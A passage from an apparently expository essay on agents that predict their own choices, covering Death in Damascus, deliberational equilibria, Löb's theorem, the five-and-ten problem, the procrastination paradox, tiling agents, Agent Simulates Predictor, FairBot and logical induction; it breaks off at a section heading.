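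Procrastinate may not be sure what he would do. If he thinks he would write the review with probability q, accepting has an expected value of 10q, so he should accept only if q is above 0.6. This calculation seems to let him use his own laziness as an excuse. White discusses two objections of this kind. The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that someone who predicts his own free conduct treats it as though it were not up to him. David Enoch points out that "I'm not gonna" is no answer to someone who tells you to save a drowning child.

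White answers both by separating present choices from later ones. His example is a woman who would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but knows that she usually says something cruel to her on the phone. How she speaks will be up to her, and she will be responsible for it, but resolving beforehand to be kind can't guarantee that she will be, so she can reasonably send an email instead. The person beside the drowning child has no such excuse, because he is deciding now whether to help, and his present unwillingness doesn't change what he has reason to do.

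Planning around a weakness differs from taking advantage of it. White describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to tell a friend's secret eventually. Pierre reasons that he may as well tell it today, when it will impress the popular crowd. If he is sure to tell it at some point, he is right by expected value alone. White objects that gaining popularity is not a good enough reason to betray a friend, and that Pierre's expectation that he will do so anyway doesn't make it one.

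White therefore proposes that a planner may choose a second-best plan only for reasons that don't conflict with the best plan. The daughter sends an email to spare her mother's feelings, and a kind phone call would have been best for the same reason. Pierre could tell the secret today if he expected to reveal it later in a way that would hurt his friend much more. Hieronymi accepts a similar limit. She thinks a person can plan for her own poor decision, in order to reduce the damage, without deceiving herself.

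White notes that the rule excludes nothing if all reasons come down to a single value, such as total happiness. It also doesn't cover every suspicious case. In his example, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet, because she will probably start again and a new one would cost $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, but the packet makes quitting harder. White is unsure whether this calls for another rule, since a small increase in her chance of quitting may be worth far more than $10. Patty's prediction also makes her more likely to start again, because it leads her to keep the packet.

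### Predictions that confirm themselves

The same thing can happen without any weakness of will. Suppose a programmer is starting a project and could build either an ambitious version or a modest one. She should begin by redesigning the basic data types and architecture if she will build the ambitious version, but keep extending her prototype if she will build the modest one. What she should do this week depends on what she will decide later, and that decision depends in turn on what she does this week, because she learns about the problem by working on it. A writer faces the same difficulty when choosing between studying a field in depth and checking only the point he wants to make.

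Suppose the finished project would have these values:

| | Ambitious version | Modest version |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign first | 10 | 3 |
| Extend the prototype | 2 | 6 |

If she starts with a probability of 0.2 that she will choose the ambitious version, redesigning has an expected value of 4.4 and extending the prototype 5.2, so she extends the prototype. The modest version is then worth 6 and the ambitious one 2, so she chooses the modest one. If she starts at 0.4, redesigning is worth 5.8 and extending 4.4, so she redesigns. The ambitious version is then worth 10 and the modest one 3, so she chooses the ambitious one. Both predictions come true, but she ends up with 6 instead of 10 when she starts with the lower probability.

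If she knew these values and trusted herself to follow through, she could choose the best whole plan without predicting her later choice. In Hieronymi's similar account, people whose agency is working well can choose their future decisions now instead of planning around them. But a programmer who doesn't yet know whether the ambitious version is feasible can't choose the whole plan with confidence. She has to predict what she will conclude, and her conclusion depends partly on which question she investigates first.

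### Death in Damascus

Predictions can also undermine themselves. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death goes by an appointment book that was written in advance and always names the city where the person will be.

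Suppose survival is worth 10 to the man, death is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 2. Let p be his probability that he will stay in Damascus. Because the book is always right, p is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Causal decision theory tells him to evaluate each act using his present probabilities for things the act cannot affect, such as what the book already says. This gives

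U(stay) = 10(1 − p) and U(go) = 10p − 2.

If he is 90 percent sure that he will stay, staying is worth 1 and going is worth 7, so he leans towards Aleppo. If he is 80 percent sure that he will go, staying is worth 8 and going is worth 0, so he leans back towards Damascus. The options are equal only when he is 60 percent sure that he will stay (p = 0.6), where each is worth 4. Skyrms calls this a deliberational equilibrium, because he then has no reason to lean further either way.

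Whether he reaches it depends on how he revises his leaning. Skyrms uses a rule that the mathematician John Nash devised for games. The man first averages the values of his options, weighted by their current probabilities. If staying is worth more than this average, c is the difference, and his new probability of staying is

(k·p + c) / (k + c).

If going is worth more, he applies the same rule to the probability of going. The constant k measures his caution, and a larger k makes him adjust the probability more slowly. At p = 0.5, staying is worth 5, going is worth 3, and the average is 4, so c = 1. With k = 10, his probability of staying rises to 6/11, or about 0.55. With k = 1, it rises to 0.75.

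| Revision | Probability of staying, k = 10 | Probability of staying, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The cautious man gets steadily closer to 0.6. The hasty man always moves in the right direction but overshoots, and ends up alternating between about 0.90 and 0.14. Someone who became certain at each revision that he would choose whichever option then looked better would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

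More thinking helps only the cautious man, and soon helps even him very little. After five revisions, his options differ in value by less than 0.2. He never reaches exactly 0.6 in a finite number of steps, so he has to decide when he is close enough.

The calculation appears to need the self-predictions that Levi forbids. Rabinowicz sees a point in favour of such predictions, because they explain why deliberation can be unstable in this way. A defender of Levi could say that p measures the strength of an unfinished intention. But that strength could still be evidence about the appointment book, so this reply would change the description of the calculation more than its result.

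### What to do at the equilibrium

In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius accepted that a 60 percent leaning towards Damascus doesn't determine where the man should go, and argued that a rational decision can be a state of divided confidence. On his account, the man has decided rationally once his probabilities reach the equilibrium, although he hasn't tossed a coin or chosen a city. The obvious objection is that he must still be somewhere tomorrow, and the theory doesn't specify where.

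Joyce argued in 2012 that the man may pick either city once he reaches the equilibrium, because both then have the same expected utility. Joyce also held that the man should not act on his calculations before that point, because they leave out relevant and readily available evidence about his own leaning. If he picks Aleppo, he will become confident that Death is there and wish he had stayed in Damascus. Joyce doesn't count this regret against the choice, since it rests on evidence the man could get only by choosing.

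Joyce's answer is less convincing when one option seems clearly worse. Andy Egan described a man who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The man would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is nearly certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he should not press it. Yet as he becomes more confident that he won't press it, he also becomes more confident that he is not a psychopath and that pressing would be safe. At the equilibrium, Joyce's view permits him to press.

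Arif Ahmed raised another objection in 2014. Suppose the man in Damascus can pay a small fee to let a fair coin choose his city, and that the book cannot predict how the coin lands. If he chooses for himself, he always dies. If he uses the coin, he survives half the time and makes the journey half the time, for an average of 4 before the fee. But according to causal decision theory, the coin is worth the average of staying and going, so after any fee it is always worth less than the better of the two, and he would refuse it. A causal theorist can correctly reply that Death is already in one of the cities and the coin cannot move him. That is unlikely to reassure the man, who knows that everyone who refuses the coin dies.

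A theory that treats the man's own act as evidence avoids the cycle. If he stays, Death is in Damascus and he gets 0. If he goes, Death is in Aleppo and he gets −2, so he should stay. This calculation uses only the probability of Death's location given each act. As Rabinowicz notes, an agent can have these conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to the acts themselves.

### From rational norms to real agents

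These arguments support two modest norms. A person should not treat the likelihood of her present choice as a reason for making it, as Spohn, Levi, Joyce and White all agree. She may take her likely later choices into account, within limits such as White's.

Neither norm shows how well people can predict themselves. Logicians have proved limits on what formal agents can predict about their own actions, and some algorithms use uncertain self-predictions to choose. But how accurately a person predicts her own resolve, and how many times she will change her mind before she settles, are empirical questions. Skyrms's rule describes one way a rational agent could revise its leanings, and its value of k does not measure anyone's caution.

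Procrastinate could therefore follow both norms and still choose badly. If he gives himself a 30 percent chance of writing the review, he should decline, and the book gets a review worth 6. But if his real chance was 90 percent, accepting would have been worth 9. He will not discover the mistake from this invitation, because declining it prevents him from finding out whether he would have written the review.

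## Proofs about agents that reason about their own actions

Professor Procrastinate could have predicted himself better by keeping a record of the reviews he had finished. Other predictions fail however much the predictor knows. Suppose a program has to go left or right. It consults a second program that predicts which way it will go, and then it goes the other way. The prediction is always wrong, even if the predictor has the first program's complete code and unlimited time.

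This is a diagonal argument, a kind of proof that constructs something that differs from every entry on a list. It rules out only predictions that the program sees before it moves. An observer who knows the rule and overhears the prediction can say where the program will go. *Embedded Agency* points out that a predictor facing such an agent is either inaccurate or keeps its prediction from the agent. A predictor could also steer an agent that tends to do what it hears. If the agent would go left on hearing "left" and right on hearing "right", either prediction would be accurate, so the predictor could decide where the agent goes by choosing which one to announce.

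### Predicting a decision faster than making it

An agent that plans around its own later choices would like to predict them without doing all the thinking twice. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) argues that no method can always do this. It treats every decision maker as a program that reads a description of a yes-or-no question and answers it. If the program's running time is unlimited, no general method can predict its answer. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish.

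Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considered programs with a time limit T, which grows with the length of the descriptions involved. If a program hasn't answered by the deadline, its answer counts as "no". Anyone can predict such a decider by running a copy of it until the deadline, so the only open question is whether a faster method would always work.

Lloyd assumes, for contradiction, that a general method can always find a decider's answer within time T. He numbers all the deciders and builds a new one, g. Given the number k, g uses the fast method to find out how decider k answers when given its own number, and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g also finishes within the limit and has a number of its own. When g is given that number, it has to give the opposite of the answer it gives, which is impossible. Any general method must therefore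 sometimes take longer than T.

Lloyd concludes that a decider cannot, in general, know what she will decide without at least as much effort as deciding takes. The proof shows only that no shortcut works for every decider and every question. A man who has ordered porridge every morning for ten years can still predict tomorrow's order in a second. Lloyd also notes that fallible methods can have lower and lower failure rates, though some failures always remain. A bounded planner can therefore use shortcuts to predict many of its later decisions, if it doesn't need a guarantee.

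### Löb's theorem

Some researchers have studied agents that do require guarantees. A proof-based agent acts on what it can prove about the consequences of its actions in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. One example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about the agent's own program and about what PA itself can prove.

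Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows why such an agent cannot prove that whatever it can prove is true. If a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the danger with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Suppose the hypothesis is false. A system that proved the seemingly safe statement "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would then prove the false hypothesis too.

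The proof of the theorem uses the self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then S is true". The proof starts from the assumption that the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true".

1. If L is provable, then the system proves what L asserts, which is "if L is provable, then S is true".
2. If L is provable, the system can also check the proof, so it proves "L is provable".
3. The system can combine these two results to prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
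4. By the assumption, if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
5. Step 4 is exactly what L asserts. The system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it has proved L.
6. The system can now prove that L is provable, and by step 4 it can prove S.

If S is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system can never prove that its own proofs can be trusted. The argument requires very little of the system. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy meet its requirements, and become inconsistent when they include sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two logics designed to avoid this inconsistency.

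### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can make a proof-based agent choose badly in the simplest decision imaginable. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. In *Embedded Agency*, it runs this program:

1. For some length of time, search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
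2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

The world is an even shorter program, which pays the agent whatever amount it takes. The agent knows both programs in full. Line 1 seems likely to find only the true amounts, $5 and $10. If it does, the agent will go on to line 3 and take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". If S is provable, the search finds a proof, and line 2 makes the agent take 5 because 5 is greater than 0. The first half of S is then true, since the agent takes 5 and gets 5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take 10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever the part after "if" is false. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this implication by reading its own program. By Löb's theorem,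 it can therefore prove S, so it takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it would be just as true with $1 million in place of $0. To choose well, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, which the "if" of logic doesn't express. Experience won't correct the agent either, because it never takes the $10.

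People who know what they will do can make equally strange predictions about the alternative. Someone who is certain she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd prediction does her no harm because it is about the worse option.

The program treats the two notes differently, since it takes the $10 by default and needs a proof to take the $5. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges that this is slightly unfair and considers an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions pay, then takes the action with the higher proven payoff. If the agent tries short proofs first, it soon finds the honest proof and takes the $10. But if the world's program does a complicated calculation before paying the same amounts, the honest proof gets longer, while a spurious proof can skip the calculation and stay short, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

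Making the agent uncertain doesn't help much either. If it is 95 percent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can find the same spurious proof about that 95 percent. Uncertainty can also give the agent new bad reasons for its choices. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, and it may go left for that reason alone, without having learned anything about the paths.

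### The chicken rule

An agent can block the spurious proof by applying the diagonal argument to its own actions. Under the chicken rule, it first searches for proofs that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose an agent with the chicken rule could prove "if I take 10, I get 0". The world's program is simple, so the agent can also prove "if I take 10, I get 10". It cannot get both amounts, so it can prove that it will not take 10. The rule then makes it take 10, which means its formal system has proved something false. If the system proves only truths, this can't happen, so the agent never finds the spurious proof and takes the $10. The rule prevents spurious proofs without ever being triggered, because the agent would take any action it had proved it would not take.

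The agent has to search somewhat longer for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about their consequences, because the proof of "I will not take 10" is a few lines longer than the spurious proof it comes from. The rule also protects the agent only if the proof system proves only truths, and the agent cannot prove that it does. Even with the rule, if the world is too complicated for the agent to work out what it would get by taking either note, the agent proves nothing useful and falls back on its default.

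In a looser version for agents that use probabilities, an agent that is too sure it will take one action takes another. It occasionally tries every action, so it can learn what each leads to, but it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her intentions. If she occasionally steals at random, the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly, so she could conclude that stealing pays. But if she made stealing her normal policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire her.

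### The procrastination paradox

The five-and-ten agent makes one choice, but an agent with a plan also has to reason about choices it will make later. This is easier if it trusts that its later reasoning will be sound. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how such trust can prevent the agent from ever acting.

The agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave it for the next day, when it will face the same choice with the same program. It presses unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. On the first day, it reasons, "Tomorrow I will either press the button or find a proof that waiting is at least as good. If I find such a proof, its conclusion is true, because my reasoning is sound. Either way, someone will press the button, so waiting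 today is at least as good as pressing today." The agent therefore waits. It reasons the same way every day after that, so nobody ever presses the button.

Procrastinate fails to write his review because he doesn't follow his plan, but this agent follows its reasoning perfectly. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction with no base case, because each day's claim depends on the next day's. If there were a last day, the agent on that day could not pass the task on, so it would press the button, and the earlier agents would have been right to wait.

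A version with probabilities fails in the same way. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that gives correct probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult it. An agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Otherwise it may press or not. Suppose the probability that anyone presses the button from day 5 onwards were below 1. The probability for day 6 onwards would then also be below 1, so the agent on day 5 would have to press, which would make the first probability 1. The oracle must therefore always report that someone will press the button, and this is consistent with nobody pressing it.

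### What the repairs cost

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove that its own proofs are true. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button on the first day. It also cannot complete a similar argument for leaving anything else to a later self. Fallenstein and Soares show that it cannot justify even obviously safe changes to its own program. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) states that an agent that reasons about its successors has to avoid both inconsistency and conservatism.

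*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve of building other agents very similar to themselves, and is named for the repeating pattern this creates. An agent tiles if it trusts successors or later selves that decide the way it does, and so would choose to keep that way of deciding. A planner needs something like this trust whenever it leaves part of a decision for later. Otherwise it has to do all its later thinking now, and by Lloyd's argument there is no general shortcut for that.

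One repair is for each later self to use a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the axiom that whatever ZFC proves is true, and let each further theory add the same axiom about the one before it. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. In the button problem, such an agent could wait for seven days at most, because on the eighth it would be using plain ZFC and would have to press. But it could also rewrite itself only seven times, even if an eighth rewrite would be a great improvement. Fallenstein and Soares call this solution unsatisfactory.

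An endless series could instead run the other way, with every theory trusting the next one. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem about such series by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory extends PA and proves that the next is fully sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "numbers" larger than all of these. The theories can be consistent, but they are wrong about ordinary numbers. In such a model, it can be true that someone presses the button on some day, even though that day's number comes after every day that will ever arrive.

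Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising series, in which each theory trusts the next only about statements that something holds at every time, where a computation can check each time separately. "The agent never destroys the world" is one such statement. An agent with this limited trust can approve an unlimited number of rewrites. It cannot use this trust to put off pressing the button, because "Someone will press the button on some day" does not have this form.

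The restriction is less severe if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and each day's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Rewards more than 50 days away add less than 0.05 to the total, and the agent can make the bound on the remainder as small as it likes by checking more days. Fallenstein and Soares use this to put comparisons between total discounted rewards into the permitted form, provided the rewards and discount factors can be computed.

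Discounting also resolves the button problem directly. If pressing today is worth 1 and pressing tomorrow is worth 0.9, the agent can't prove that waiting is just as good. But the agent then has to care less about the distant future. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant is unsure whether we should want this, and asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that exists indefinitely.

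Another reply is to keep the agent patient but drop the assumption that it can always press later. If there is a 1 percent chance each night that the button breaks for good, waiting a day is worth at most 0.99, while pressing now is worth 1. The agent should then press now, even if it is sure that its later self would press a working button. This reply works only if the failure is permanent. If the later self instead had a 1 percent chance of forgetting to press each day and could try again the next, the chance of forgetting forever would be zero, so waiting would lose nothing, but the agent would still press the button eventually.

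Some participants in the same discussion doubt that the paradox matters, since nobody passes a task on forever. The reply is that people see at once that someone has to press the button on some particular day, so a formal agent that misses this lacks something human reasoning has. Deadlines remove the paradox for a bounded planner, but they don't settle how far it should trust its later selves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, though the oracle's agents still never had to press the button.

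### Agent Simulates Predictor

Each agent so far has only had to predict itself. When someone else is also predicting it, an agent can lose money by deducing too much. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either one closed box or both that box and a second one that always contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

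Gary Drescher raised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and Vladimir Slepnev described a formal model of it in 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two such cases. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound.

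| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC, up to a fixed length | PA, no limit |
| Predictor's search | PA, no limit | ZFC, up to a fixed length |
| Agent's choice | Closed box only | Both boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the left-hand case, the agent cannot run the predictor's search, which has no limit. But it knows that PA proves only truths and that PA can trace the agent's own, limited computation. It can therefore prove that the predictor will expect it to take only the closed box if and only if it does so, and therefore that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that any other choice pays more, so it takes only the closed box.

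In the right-hand case, the predictor's search is finite, and the agent can follow it to the end. If the agent finds that the closed box is full, it can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so it takes both. If it finds the box empty, it can prove that taking both pays $1,000 and cannot prove that anything pays more, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove in a few steps that the agent takes both boxes either way, so it leaves the closed box empty.

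The winning agent has the stronger axioms, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its success. The losing agent has worked out the prediction before choosing and treats it as settled. In a similar problem, the predictor fills the closed box only if it finds a short proof that the agent will leave the other one. An agent that stops thinking early can reason that if it takes only the closed box, its reasoning will be short enough for the predictor to follow, and so it gets the million. If it thinks for much longer, the predictor can no longer follow its reasoning, and the box stays empty.

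A causal decision theorist would say that the losing agent chose correctly, since the money was already in the box or not. The problem may also be unfair, because the agent's payoff depends on how it reasons as well as on what it does, and one could just as easily invent a problem that rewards agents for choosing alphabetically. But people do respond to how others reason. The interviewer prefers a guard who would not even calculate whether she could get away with stealing. A commenter on the formal version gives another defence of taking both boxes, that the agent's system cannot prove that the predictor's is consistent. The commenter is worried, though, that the agent can prove that the closed box alone pays nothing, but not that it pays a million.

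### Choosing a policy early

One reply is that the agent should choose a policy early in its reasoning, covering every result that later thinking might produce, and then keep to it. At that stage, the agent has not yet worked out what the predictor did, so the prediction still seems to depend on the policy it picks. A policy of taking only the closed box, whatever the agent proves later, then looks better than a policy of taking both. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page includes Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* among its posts on the subject.

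The same idea applies to observations. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then announces his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, while Bob does best by being accurate. If Alice sees a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she commits beforehand to hiding every card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. A player who chooses a policy only after seeing her card will be tempted to show a low one.

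Updateless decision theory generalises this: an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. *Embedded Agency* notes that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee all the possible situations. A bounded planner keeps thinking of new ones. If it fixes its policy too early, it can't use what it would have learned by thinking longer, but if it waits too long, it will already have worked out the prediction. It needs to know when to stop thinking about some things while it continues to think about others.

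When several agents reason in this way, they can end up in a commitment race. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one visibly commits to refusing anything under $80, the other must choose between $20 and nothing, so each wants to commit first. Since they can predict each other's reasoning, an agent can come first by thinking for less time, so that the other has to respond to its commitment as a fact. If both hurry and demand $80, neither gets anything. An agent that thought longer could have foreseen this, but it would have given up its chance to commit first.

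### When proofs have a limited length

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but real agents have to stop searching for one eventually. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

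Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch put the problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either guessed that both copies would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Defection is an easy guess because each copy waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither seems able to go first. Let S(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of S(k) within the limit, each copy finds it and cooperates, so S(k) is true. Except for the limit, this implication has the form that Löb's theorem requires. Critch's theorem states that if a system can prove the implication for every k, it can also prove S(k) for every k above some threshold.

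The threshold is there because all the steps in the proof of Löb's theorem must now fit within the length limit. They can fit because even a very large number takes little space to write. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters, for example, takes only 333 binary digits. The space the steps need grows roughly with the number of digits in k, so a large k leaves plenty of room. This assumes that a proof doesn't become enormously longer when it is encoded in the system's own language. Critch expects the encoded length to grow only in proportion to the proof's length in practical theorem provers.

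FairBot cannot be exploited, since it defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. It also doesn't need an exact copy of itself as a partner, unlike an earlier program that cooperated only with opponents whose code was identical to its own, so that a single added comment made it defect. Critch proves that if two programs each cooperate when they find a proof that the other will, they will cooperate with each other as long as their limits are large enough. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses another approach, in which programs cooperate by simulating each other. In one design, a program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The outright cooperation provides the base case that the button-pressing agent lacked, and if its probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends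 after 20 levels on average.

The bounded theorem makes it harder for proof-based agents to choose a policy early. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent would have to choose early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's conclusions about it are true, and there is probably no such moment. If the agent could prove in advance that any such conclusion is true if the predictor reaches it, the agent would satisfy the theorem's condition and could then prove the conclusions themselves, including ones it had no other reason to believe.

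Limiting proof length weakens the Löbian obstacle in one respect. For a single fixed limit, a system can prove that its short proofs are trustworthy by listing every string within the limit and checking which ones are proofs. But with 50 symbols and a limit of only 100 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings to check. An agent could use this method to trust a much weaker later self, but it would take more computation than any bounded planner could perform.

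The five-and-ten problem still arises when the agent can only find proofs up to a length limit k. Let S(k) now be the statement that an agent with limit k gets $5 if it takes the $5 and $0 if it takes the $10. A proof of S(k) within the limit would make the agent take the $5, which would make S(k) true, and the agent can prove this for every k. By Critch's theorem, S(k) is then provable for every k above some threshold, and for large k the proof is short enough for the agent to find. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold. An agent with a large enough limit therefore takes the $5, while one whose limit is too small to find any proof takes the $10 by default.

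## Agents that predict themselves with probabilities

A proof-based agent only distinguishes statements it has proved from those it hasn't, so it treats an unproved near certainty the same as a wild guess. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats this as a problem of logical uncertainty, that is, of how to assign something like probabilities to statements one has neither proved nor disproved.

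Under ordinary probability theory, a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. A reasoner must therefore be as sure of any true claim about a remote digit of π as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, a requirement that worried Savage.

### A market in sentences

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a stock market. Each sentence is a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false. The inductor sets the prices each day, and these are its probabilities for the sentences. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The traders are programs that must compute their orders for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited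 but its possible winnings are not.

Suppose the inductor considers a later digit of π every day, and always sets a price of 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader that sells these shares has to pay out about one time in ten, so it gains 20 cents a share on average. If it keeps its bets small until earlier ones have paid out, it risks little and its winnings grow forever. The inductor can prevent this only by lowering the price towards 10 cents, which it can learn to do long before anyone computes the digits.

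Traders also exploit inconsistent prices. If "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" both cost 70 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.40 and never pay out more than $1. Over a long series of such pairs, the inductor learns to keep each pair's total at or below $1, even if the programs are still running.

The paper's algorithm sets prices by combining a growing number of traders into one large trader with a budget. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the gains over all days total at most $1. Such prices always exist because traders' orders must change continuously with the price, which prevents a trader from jumping from buying to selling at an exact price.

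### A sentence about its own price

This requirement lets the inductor handle a sentence that would otherwise be a paradox: "On day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents." If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and buyers gain 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and sellers keep the 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that over a sequence of such sentences, the price converges to 80 cents.

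Each of these sentences is still either true or false, because the price on a given day is a definite number. But the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. To these traders, the price looks 80 percent likely to be slightly below 80 cents. If that looked more likely, buying at 80 cents would be profitable.

The inductor avoids the diagonal argument because it learns its own prices only to within a small margin that shrinks over time.

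The oracles from the procrastination paradox avoid it in a similar way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that if a program is designed to contradict its oracle, the oracle must answer the program's question with ½. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to let players in a game predict themselves and one another. No program can compute such an oracle exactly, whereas a logical inductor is an ordinary but extremely slow program.

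### Trusting later beliefs

A planner needs to know what it will think later as well as what it thinks now. Let Eₙ(X) be the inductor's expected value on day n for some quantity X, such as the payoff of a plan, and let m be a later day. The sign ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₙ(Xₙ)) and Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

The first statement means that the inductor's expectation matches what it expects that expectation to be. The second means that its expectation today matches what it expects to expect on day m. If it priced a plan at 0.5 today while expecting an average price of 0.7 later, traders could profit by buying now and selling later. The inductor may expect its opinion to change, but it cannot foresee the direction.

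Their self-trust theorem shows, roughly, that if the inductor supposes it will later give a sentence a probability above p, then under that supposition it already gives the sentence a probability of at least about p. For example, even if the inductor now thinks a conjecture is probably false, it gives the conjecture a probability of at least about 95 percent on the supposition that it will later be more than 95 percent confident in it.

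This resembles Skyrms's condition M, which Good's theorem requires when an agent thinks instead of observing. But the inductor rightly violates the exact version of that condition. One example is the sentence "On day m, I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5." The sentence is false if its probability on day m is 0.5 or more. Conditional on that, the inductor gives it a probability near 0 today, and so disagrees with its later self. The theorem about the inductor allows for this by using a blurred threshold, which gives a case more weight the further the later probability is above p.

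A logical inductor can also learn to trust a proof system that cannot prove its own consistency. If it works from Peano arithmetic, it becomes nearly certain that the axioms yield no contradiction in proofs up to any length a program can compute, but it never becomes certain that they yield none at all. Its trust comes from experience with proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

### Guarantees without a date

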